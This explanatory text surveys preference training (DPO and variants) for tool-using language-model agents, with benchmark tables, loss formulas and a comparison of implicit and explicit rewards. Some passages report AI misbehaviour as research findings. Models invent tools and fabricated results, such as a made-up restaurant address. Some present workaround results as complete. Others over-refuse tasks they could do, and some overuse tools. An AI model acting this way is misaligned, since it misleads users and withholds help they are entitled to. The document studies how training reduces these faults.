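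But the SFT term is much stronger than the DPO term. The coefficient for raising the log-probability of the expert's edit is about 0.5, while the coefficient for lowering that of the wrong edit is about 0.0006. The method also skips states where the model produces no usable wrong action, so the SFT term concentrates on decisions that the model often gets wrong, which may explain part of the benefit. Repeating the training on the same states without the DPO term would show how much the comparison with wrong actions adds.

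#### Writing the same decision in several formats

Two tool calls can differ in style as well as substance. If the expert's calls always follow one layout and the model's mistakes tend to follow another, DPO can increase the margin by learning the layout.

Chen and Yuille therefore choose a format at random each time a pair appears in training and write both actions in it. Of the four formats, one puts the call after the word "Action", another puts it between tags that mark a tool call, and the other two repeat these layouts with new tool names. For example, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`, both in the call and in the model's list of available tools. The better decision is the same in every format, while preferences for a particular layout should tend to average out.

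They also insert a call to the wrong tool and an error message into the history before some expert actions, then train the model to choose the same expert action anyway. This gives the model some practice at carrying on after a mistake.

#### Results

The table compares methods for training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same expert trajectories. Each score is an average over three runs. StableToolBench tests tool calls, and Mind2Web tests single steps on recorded web pages. Dynamic fine-tuning is a variant of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that changes the weight of each token in the loss.

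| Method | τ-bench retail | StableToolBench | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.5 | 65.2 | 35.2 |
| SFT | 21.7 | 78.5 | 45.6 |
| SFT with varied formats | 23.8 | 92.2 | 52.4 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 33.0 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO (whole trajectories) | 20.9 | 92.5 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 40.0 | 88.6 | Not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 | 94.1 | 64.4 |

On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO almost doubled the SFT model's success rate and did about as well as GRPO. Their scores differed by 1.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method (3.5 points for Agentic-DPO and 2.5 for GRPO). ETO's runs varied so widely that its average is a poor predictor of a single run's result. With the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, Agentic-DPO beat GRPO by about three points.

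The source of the gain differs between tests. On StableToolBench, SFT with varied formats came within two points of Agentic-DPO. On τ-bench, varying the formats added only 2.1 points to SFT, while dynamic fine-tuning added 11.3 without preference pairs. A better form of SFT can therefore provide more than half of the improvement on τ-bench.

On τ-bench, an Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. GRPO has to generate whole conversations with the simulated user for every update, whereas the main extra work in Agentic-DPO is processing a second action. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, which Chen and Yuille give as the reason it did relatively badly on StableToolBench.

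They tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time. These figures are for the 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench. The altered tasks describe the same problems differently, for example by renaming tools or adding irrelevant ones.

| Version | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| No format variation | 88.5% | 75.3% |
| No inserted mistakes | 89.2% | 78.5% |
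| Neither | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| No SFT term during DPO | 72.5% | 68.2% |
| No SFT before DPO | 0% | 0% |

Without SFT at the start, the model's output drifted from the required format until a program could no longer read any of it. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model also scored 0%. Varying the formats and histories made little difference on the original tasks but added about nine points on the altered ones. The benefit extended to changes the model hadn't seen in training, such as replacing tool names with opaque labels. Accuracy averaged 86.9% across seven kinds of unseen change.

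The τ-bench trajectories and test tasks both came from that benchmark's public release, so a separate benchmark better measures how well the skill transfers. Chen and Yuille trained the 9-billion-parameter model on ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples, and tested it on BFCL-v3, an earlier version of the function-calling benchmark above. SFT lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 51.5% on the "Live" tasks and from 82.7% to 81.9% on the others. Agentic-DPO raised it slightly, to 57.2% and 84.2% respectively.

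#### States the expert never visited

Agentic-DPO learns only at states in the expert trajectories. If the expert always orders the right jacket size, the model gets no practice at telling a customer that the wrong size will arrive and that the order can't be edited again, though it may still occasionally make that mistake. The inserted mistakes help only a little, because they are harmless calls that return an error and leave the right next action unchanged. Chen and Yuille recommend the method for tasks where expert trajectories cover the important decisions, and suggest that reinforcement learning may still be better when a task requires exploration.

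The method also assumes that any action different from the expert's is worse. Suppose the expert checks the stock before looking up the order, and the model would do the reverse. Either sequence works, but the model's first tool call differs from the expert's, so it is marked as rejected. Messages cause a similar problem, since two messages can ask the same question in different words. Continuing the task to the end from each action, as Yuan and colleagues do, would usually show that both succeed, so no pair would be created.

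### Combining single actions with longer sequences

Some skills take several actions. To get an apple from a fridge, a household robot has to walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple. Opening the fridge is useful only if the robot then takes something out. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines three DPO losses and an SFT loss in a method called hierarchical preference learning (HPL). One DPO loss compares whole trajectories, another compares everything that follows two different actions at the same step, and the third compares short groups of actions.

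GPT-4o divides each expert trajectory into groups of actions, one for each subtask, such as "find an object". The SFT model generates an alternative group with the same number of actions, starting from the same state, and the expert's group is the chosen one in the pair. The SFT model then continues from the end of each group to the end of the task five times. The difference in average reward shows how easy the two groups are to tell apart. Training starts with short groups that differ clearly and later adds longer groups and pairs with smaller differences in reward.

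Gao, Sun and colleagues tested HPL against ETO and iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), which compares what follows two actions at the same step. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. ALFWorld is the household environment and WebShop the shopping environment from ETO's experiments, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

| Method | ALFWorld, new variations | WebShop reward | InterCode-SQL reward | Average of six scores |
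|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| HPL | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 |

Comparing whole trajectories and comparing individual steps gave almost the same results here. HPL's advantage came mostly from ALFWorld, where tasks divide naturally into subtasks. On WebShop and InterCode-SQL, it led IPR by only one or two points. Removing the group loss hurt more than removing either of the other two losses. The order of training also mattered. In a separate test, mixing all the groups from the start lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3.

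The division into subtasks can be simple. Cutting each trajectory into groups of three actions gave an average score of 66.3 with the 7-billion-parameter model, although it worked less well with a smaller one. HPL suits tasks with recognisable multi-step routines and an environment that can run many continuations. A preference pair of single actions is enough for a mistake such as choosing the wrong jacket size.

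### Checking a set of tool-use pairs

Four checks on a sample of pairs before training can find most of the faults described above. They apply to any pair of single actions, including pairs that teach a model not to call a tool.

1. **Both actions come from the same state.** Compare the full text of the prompts, including the rules, the list of tools and every earlier observation. Two attempts can reach the same web page with different histories. On a checkout page, for instance, applying a discount code is right for a customer who hasn't used it and wrong for one who has.

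2. **The decisions really differ, and the rejected one is worse.** Put the arguments of both calls into a standard order and compare them, then discard any pair that matches. If the environment can return to an earlier state, continue from both actions several times. Otherwise, a person who knows the task should read a sample. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), which pairs failed and successful attempts where they diverge, discards a pair if annotations mark the rejected action as correct. It also discards a pair if the successful attempt contained an incorrect action before that point.

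3. **Both actions have the same format, and the prompt matches the one in use.** If a simple classifier can pick out the chosen action from its length and punctuation alone, DPO can learn the same shortcut. The prompt needs checking too. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, the first version of the training pairs had a bare system prompt, while the model in use also received planning advice. The model's reward got worse, and the next version added the advice to the training prompts.

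4. **The model makes the error.** Sample the current model 20 or more times at each state and count how often it takes the rejected action. If it does so 15% of the time, removing the mistake could change the outcome of many tasks. If it never does, the pair mostly teaches the model to avoid something it already avoids. The count needs repeating after each round of training, because the model's mistakes change.

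## Teaching a model when not to call a tool

Most mistakes in the earlier examples were badly chosen calls, but sometimes the model shouldn't make a call at all. A customer who writes "I need my jacket in another size" hasn't given an order number or a size, so the model should ask for them. If the customer wants the jacket gift-wrapped and the shop's software has no function for that, the model should say it can't do that. If the customer asks whether XL is larger than L, the model can answer without a call.

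SFT is a poor way to teach a model when not to call a tool. It raises the probability of the demonstrated action, but it treats an invented order number like any other text missing from the demonstration. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) points out that SFT shows the model a correct call without a plausible wrong one beside it. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports that most public datasets also contain far more examples of calling a tool than of holding back. A preference pair can mark the error directly by pairing a chosen response that asks for the order number with a rejected one that calls the tool with an invented number.

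### Asking for missing details and declining requests

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, divide a tool-using conversation into five states:

1. The conversation has just begun.
2. The right tool is clear, but some required details are missing.
3. The right tool and all the details are clear.
4. The model has called the tool and is waiting for the result.
5. The result has arrived, and the model can report it.

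A complete request goes through states 1, 3, 4 and 5. An incomplete one also passes through state 2, sometimes more than once. A request that no tool can handle stays in state 1, because the right reply is to decline.

To build the preference pairs, Jung and colleagues took complete requests from a public dataset and used GPT-4 Turbo to remove details and write the questions and answers that would recover them. The researchers created requests that the model being trained should decline by deleting the right tool from its list. In each pair, the rejected conversation handles the request in a way that would suit a different type of request.

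| Request | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Calls the tool | Asks needless questions first | 5,181 |
| Complete | Calls the tool | Declines | 2,652 |
| Incomplete | Asks, then calls | Calls without all the details | 5,181 |
| Incomplete | Asks, then calls | Declines | 2,651 |
| No suitable tool | Declines | Calls a tool | 1,129 |

For example, a user asks to convert dollars to euros but gives no amount, which the conversion tool requires. In the chosen conversation, the model first asks for the amount, and in the rejected one it calls the tool immediately. When Jung and colleagues tried this request, the SFT model made up an amount of 1,000 dollars and converted it, while the DPO model asked how much.

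The pairs compare whole conversations, with the user's turns masked. When details are missing, the chosen conversation is always longer because it includes the questions. When no tool fits, it is always shorter. Adding up log-ratios over turns would therefore favour one side for its length alone. Jung and colleagues start from DMPO, which weights each turn, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 in each conversation:

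$$w(t,T)=\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(1-\gamma^{T-k}\big)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m_\theta-\rho)$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, $t$ counts them from zero, and $m_\theta$ is the usual margin with these weights on the log-ratios. With $\gamma=0.5$, the weights in a three-turn conversation are 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24. The constant $\rho$ raises the margin needed to reach a given loss. Setting $\rho$ to 2 raises the gradient's weight on each pair at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.88.

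The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a Korean benchmark.

| Training | Correct calls | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84% | 64% | 83% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen conversations | 46% | 81% | 91% |
| SFT, then ordinary trajectory-level DPO | 86% | 81% | 87% |
| SFT, then the full method | 86% | 92% | 91% |

More SFT taught the model to ask for missing details and to decline out-of-scope requests, but it also nearly halved the rate of correct calls. DPO used the same chosen conversations without this drop, probably because the rejected response in many of its pairs is a needless question or refusal. The evidence for the extra terms in the loss is weaker. Each figure comes from a single run, and the scores are consistent with a test set of 36 incomplete requests and 23 out-of-scope ones. If those counts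 are right, the full method correctly declined two more requests than SFT did.

A different 8-billion-parameter model got worse at declining after the same training, falling from 91% to 83%. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of preference pairs that teach the model to decline. Only 1,129 pairs prefer a refusal, while 5,303 reject one.

Ross and colleagues also compared SFT with preference training. For the latter, they used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a variant of DPO that accounts for how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. A language model rewrote requests so that a required detail was missing or the available tool did not quite fit. For instance, a user might ask for students' grades when the tool holds only their personal records. The correct kind of reply became the chosen response, and a wrong kind became the rejected one. Half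 of the dataset paired correct calls with damaged copies to protect the model's ability to call tools.

| Model and training | Correct calls | Avoids irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool-use SFT | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, SFT with the new examples added | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, ordinary SFT, then RPO | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary tool-use SFT | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, SFT with the new examples added | 57.5% | 61.0% |
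| 8B, ordinary SFT, then RPO | 62.5% | 78.1% |

RPO reduced unnecessary tool calls more than SFT did and lost fewer correct ones. The two datasets had different mixes of examples, so the choice of loss function may not explain the whole difference.

### Not inventing tools or results

A model may claim to have used a tool that doesn't exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this with 296 tools. They wrote requests that only the matching tool could answer, then removed that tool and gave the model either no tools or a single irrelevant one. A judge model counted invented tools, misuse of the irrelevant tool and made-up answers as hallucinations.

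Yin and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on synthetic tool-use tasks. In one run, the model had to write out its reasoning before each call. Another run used the same data and reward without this requirement.

| Model | Hallucinates with no tools | Hallucinates with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
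| After GRPO without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning made the model better at using tools but far more likely to invent them. It also learned the tasks better than the model trained without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself was the cause. But training on school maths problems, which involve no tools, also raised hallucination rates. The effect was smaller in some larger models. With no tools available, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 hallucinated in 4.4% of cases and the ordinary version in 1.0%.

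The DPO data contained two kinds of pair. When the tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it and the rejected one refused to. One test request was for a restaurant's address from `get_restaurant_address`, a tool the model didn't have. The original Qwen model claimed to have used it and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In a preference pair, that answer would be the rejected response.

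When no tools were available, DPO cut hallucinations by more than a third, though they stayed above the original model's level. The reward fell by 0.11, about half of what GRPO had added. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their evidence comes from one model trained on one set of preference pairs.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an experiment in which NVIDIA's developers had their model write 32 solutions to each of 2,000 maths and science questions, then used the solutions to form preference pairs. In some pairs, the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one was wrong, with or without tools available. In others, the rejected solution called a tool missing from the prompt. Training took only 50 steps with a batch size of 128, and the developers saw no loss of accuracy.

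| Test, with no tools available | Calls an invented tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science questions | 8.3% before, 0.7% after | 65.2% before, 69.2% after |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 1.3% before, 0% after | 80.9% before, 84.6% after |

Once the model stops inventing tools, it can still work out the answers to NVIDIA's questions itself, whereas it can only decline Yin and colleagues' requests. NVIDIA reports results only from tests without tools, so it's unclear whether the model still made useful calls when tools were available. NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model's training because reinforcement learning had worked about as well.

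Models can also invent an answer when a real tool finds nothing useful. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested search agents on unanswerable questions. When the search tool returned an explicit refusal, the average abstention rate of two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24% to 84%. An instruction in the prompt raised it only to 32%. Changing the tool's output can therefore be a low-compute alternative to training, but it doesn't work for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained only 3% of the time after a refusal.

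### Not calling a tool for what the model already knows

Models can make valid tool calls that they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models a Python interpreter and maths questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even on the questions it almost always answered correctly without tools.

To teach the model to rely on its own ability, Zeng and colleagues had it attempt each GSM8K training question 1,024 times. They then paired trajectories that reached the correct answer with few tool calls (such as none or one) with trajectories that made many. Suppose the question is how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8. In the chosen trajectory, the model multiplies the numbers itself and answers 96, while in the rejected one it runs three Python programs to reach the same answer.

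Their loss is ordinary DPO, written for repeated rounds in which the latest policy supplies new step-level pairs. But the training they describe is a single pass over pairs of trajectories, so it is unclear how much repetition contributed. The bracketed figures in the table are average numbers of tool-call turns. ReTool-32B had already learned to use Python through reinforcement learning.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
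|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% (2.2) | 43.3% (1.9) | 26.7% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B after DPO | 89.6% (1.6) | 33.3% (1.4) | 33.3% (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B | 87.3% (2.5) | 50.0% (3.1) | 36.7% (3.1) |
| ReTool-32B after DPO | 94.2% (0.5) | 53.3% (1.2) | 43.3% (2.5) |

ReTool-32B made 80% fewer calls on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B also made fewer calls on AIME 2024, but it got fewer answers right. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so a ten-point change in accuracy is a difference of three questions.

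Zeng and colleagues trace part of the overuse of tools to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. When they reduced the reward by 0.05 for each call, a 7-billion-parameter model went from an average of 5.1 turns to 1.7, and its accuracy dropped by about one point.

Training may not always be necessary. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed a tool. Using such a classifier to steer the model reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

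Some models call tools too rarely and need the opposite correction. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that several models used a calculator for every multiplication, while a Mistral model missed most of the cases where a calculator would have helped. The method also suits stable knowledge, such as arithmetic, better than facts that change. For example, a shop's model should check the stock every time, even if its guesses have often been right.

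### Measuring missed calls as well as needless ones

All of this training carries the same danger, that a model taught to hold back may decline tasks it could do. Developers therefore need to measure two rates on the same version of the model:

- **Correct-call rate:** the share of requests needing a tool for which the model makes the right call.
- **Correct-restraint rate:** the share of requests not needing a call, or not yet ready for one, for which the model replies properly without calling.

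With these invented counts, training improves restraint and overall accuracy but makes the model worse at tasks that need a tool.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls, out of 100 requests that need one | 90 | 70 |
| Correct restraint, out of 100 requests that don't | 60 | 95 |
| Correct overall, out of 200 | 150 | 165 |

The benefit of training depends on how many requests need a tool. If 90% of real requests do, training lowers overall accuracy from 87% to 72.5%. The trained model is more accurate only when fewer than about 64% of requests need one.

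Pötzsch and colleagues observed the opposite shift in an experiment. They had small models attempt tool calls and used the mistakes as rejected responses. In many of these mistakes, the model failed to call any tool, such as when it told a user planning a trip to Tokyo that no weather data was available even though it had a weather tool. The chosen response in every pair was a tool call. After DPO with an added SFT term, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on realistic function calls rose from 76.5% to 77.6%, but its rate of correctly ignoring irrelevant tools fell from 76% to 68%.

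The balance of pairs matters because a policy that can't yet tell when a tool is available treats every request alike. Pairs where declining is the preferred response then conflict with pairs where calling is, as if labellers had disagreed about the same two responses. With equal numbers of each, the odds of declining stay the same. If declining is preferred in 60% of pairs and $\beta=0.1$, those odds grow 58-fold on every request. A real model can lower the loss further by using its list of tools to decide when to call one, but a lopsided dataset still pushes it towards whichever response is preferred more often.

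The difference is easier to learn from matched pairs, in which the same request appears once with the right tool in the list and once without it. The chosen response is to call the tool in the first case and to decline in the second. Developers can start with equal numbers of each and adjust the mix after measuring both rates on held-out requests. Jung and colleagues also found that too low a $\beta$ or too high a $\rho$ made their model lose its ability to call tools, so those settings need checking if the correct-call rate falls.

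The score should depend on what the model does instead of calling a tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives credit for reporting that a tool failed or marking which parts of an answer the model couldn't verify. It gives none for using a workaround and presenting the result as complete.

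## How well the implicit reward holds up against an explicit reward model

Developers can use either the implicit reward or an explicit reward model to rank new responses, for example to label pairs for another round of training. The two are often about equally accurate on responses like those in the training data, but the implicit reward usually loses more accuracy when the wording changes.

A fair test trains two copies of the same SFT model on the same preference pairs. One copy is trained with DPO, and the other is given an output layer for the reward and trained as an explicit reward model. Both then score held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 50%.

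This accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the policy's own responses. A policy can write good answers and still misjudge answers from other models, which may be very different from its own. An experiment described below shows that a policy can also rank answers almost perfectly without being able to write a correct one.

### The first systematic comparison

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit rewards using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each reward on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

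On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments, so neither had a real advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate over 90% of the time, but the gap was fairly small. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% on these datasets, and by 7% at most.

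Two further tests, using Gemma-2B, changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 models wrote the responses and GPT-4 labelled them. In the other, the rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then used to rank summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

The weaker rankings also produced a weaker policy. After ordinary DPO, a Gemma-2B model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. It then trained for two more rounds on its own answers to new prompts, labelled by either the explicit or the implicit reward. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. This result comes from a single small model, but it supports using a separate reward model for online DPO.

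### Why the implicit reward depends on exact tokens

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. (Razin also led the work on likelihood displacement described earlier.) An explicit reward model reads the whole response, then multiplies each number in its hidden representation $h_{x,y}$ (called a hidden embedding in that earlier work) by a weight and adds up the results:

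$$r(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

where $u$ is the list of weights. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-ratios of the response's tokens, and the probability of each token depends on the representation of the text before it. The explicit reward model has therefore read a token before scoring it, while the implicit reward treats that token as one of many possible outputs.

To see what this changes, Razin and colleagues worked out how one gradient step on a training pair affects the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assumed that training updates only the network's final layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For the explicit reward, the change is

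$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the usual weight on the pair, $\sigma$ of minus the margin. The new response gains reward if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Hidden representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can gain reward even if the two share no words.

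For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\big[S(y_w)-S(y_l)\big],\qquad S(v)=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\rho_{k,j}(v)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\,h_{x,v_{<j}}\big\rangle$$

The sum $S(v)$ compares every position $k$ in the new response with every position $j$ in a training response $v$. The inner product measures how similar the preceding texts are, and the coefficient $\rho$ depends on the tokens themselves:

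$$\rho_{k,j}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi_\theta(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_{s}\pi_\theta(s\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(s\mid x,v_{<j})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's place. The last measures how closely the model's predictions at the two positions agree.

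$\rho$ is positive if the tokens match, and likely to be negative if they differ but could fill the same position. For example, "Yes" and "Sure" mean much the same after a question, but making "Yes" more likely there takes probability away from "Sure".

#### A one-word example

Suppose the only possible answers to a question are "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Never", and in the training pair "Yes" is the preferred answer and "No" the rejected one. DPO updates the final layer until the score of "Yes" has risen by 1 and the score of "No" has fallen by 1. Suppose the explicit reward model's hidden representation is a single number that measures agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No", 0.9 for "Sure" and −0.9 for "Never". Training raises the weight on that number from 0 to 1. The table uses $\beta=1$.

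| Answer | Role in training | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Chosen | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| No | Rejected | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 | −1.0 |
| Sure | None | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 | 0.9 |
| Never | None | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 | −0.9 |

The implicit and explicit rewards both rank the training pair correctly. But the probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" fall by the same proportion, so the implicit reward scores them equally. Before training, $\rho$ is 0.5 between "Yes" and itself and −0.3 between "Sure" and "Yes".

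#### The theorem for unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general under four assumptions:

- Every response is a single token.
- Training updates only the final layer.
- Both rewards are able to fit the training pairs perfectly.
- The two responses in each test pair never appear as responses in the training data.

The implicit reward then has an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training, however good the hidden representations are, because the final layer has a separate row of weights for each token and the rows for unseen tokens receive no gradient. The explicit reward can do much better. Its weights come to point in the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin, so it ranks a new pair correctly whenever the chosen response lies further along that direction than the rejected one.

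Real responses are longer and share most of their tokens with the training data, and DPO normally updates every layer. The theorem therefore explains a mechanism but can't be used to predict the size of the gap. Razin and colleagues contrast it with a result by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

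### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues' first experiment tested the effect of rewording responses. Using statements from a dataset of personality questions, they trained every layer of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was only about 2% accurate.

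An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward nearly always scored the wrong answer higher, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time. The wording may have contributed, because both paraphrased agreements begin with "My", as did half of the disagreements in training, and DPO had lowered the probability of that opening. The experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but 2% is not a typical accuracy for paraphrased text.

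The main experiments used six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Training accuracy was above 99% for both implicit and explicit rewards, so a difference in fit to the training data doesn't explain the results. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The other tests came from RewardMATH and RewardBench, an earlier version of the reward model benchmark used to test AuxDPO.

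| Training data | Test data | What changed | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | Nothing | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased responses | Wording | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | French responses | Wording | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Spanish responses | Wording | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | Subject | 51.3% | 73.7% |
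| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Subject | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Subject | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | Nothing | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | Wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | Subject | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Subject | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward did better in every case where only the wording changed. In the most extreme case, both rewards had learned to rank maths solutions almost perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy was close to chance on maths solutions from another source.

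When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well or better on average. Its advantage came from the code tests and from the RewardBench maths test after training on chat data. On the other subject changes, the two rewards were within about a point of each other, and after training on maths neither could rank chat answers. The maths result is odd because the implicit reward did better on that test after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on maths (51.5%), so superficial features of the test's answers may matter a good deal. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards can do better on a new subject.

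On ordinary held-out chat pairs, Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward 10.6 points behind the explicit one, whereas the two were level in Lin and colleagues' earlier experiments. Razin and colleagues argue that new answers to similar prompts already involve a change of wording, which may explain part of the gap. Their small training sets may also have contributed, since Shi and colleagues' theory suggests that DPO can need more preference pairs than a reward model.

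*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, gives indirect support for the gap. The implicit reward of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4, while four explicit reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0. But the models learned from different data. The benchmark also sums the log-ratios over tokens, whereas Tülu 3's training loss divides that sum by length, so the benchmark doesn't test quite the same reward that the training fitted.

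### Other explanations for the gap

Before this work, some researchers suspected that the implicit reward suffers because DPO also has to produce a policy, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks with ten points each. The chosen response was always a valid route, and the rejected one never was.

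| Test on new networks | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks valid routes above invalid ones | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Writes a valid route | Not applicable | 0% |

The DPO model's implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit reward model, although the DPO model never wrote a valid route, even for the networks it had trained on. A model can therefore learn to rank answers without learning to generate valid ones.

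The implicit reward measures the relative change in a response's probability, which can be large even if the response remains very unlikely. A policy can give every correct response a lead of $\delta$ in implicit reward over incorrect ones without multiplying the total probability of correct responses by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could still need about 45 million attempts to produce one.

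This finding is about ranking accuracy, so the difficulty of generating good answers may still explain why some DPO policies write worse responses than RLHF policies.

Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences between the rewards, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one test, the explicit reward averaged the representations at every token of the response. In the other, the implicit reward left out the reference policy. The gap remained in both cases. They also tried a third kind of reward, in which the model reads a response and is asked whether it is correct, and the score is the probability that the model answers "Yes". This reward was about as robust to rewording as the ordinary explicit one, which supports the idea that the explicit reward's advantage comes from reading the response first.

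### Random errors in the labels

Real preference labels contain mistakes, and these affect both rewards. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are the wrong way round, at random. If a share $p$ of correct labels would favour one response, the recorded share is

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a response preferred 95% of the time appears to be preferred 86% of the time, and the ideal reward margin falls from 2.9 to 1.8. With enough data, such errors shrink the margins of both the implicit and explicit rewards but don't reverse their rankings, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. A model trained on limited data can also memorise the wrong labels.

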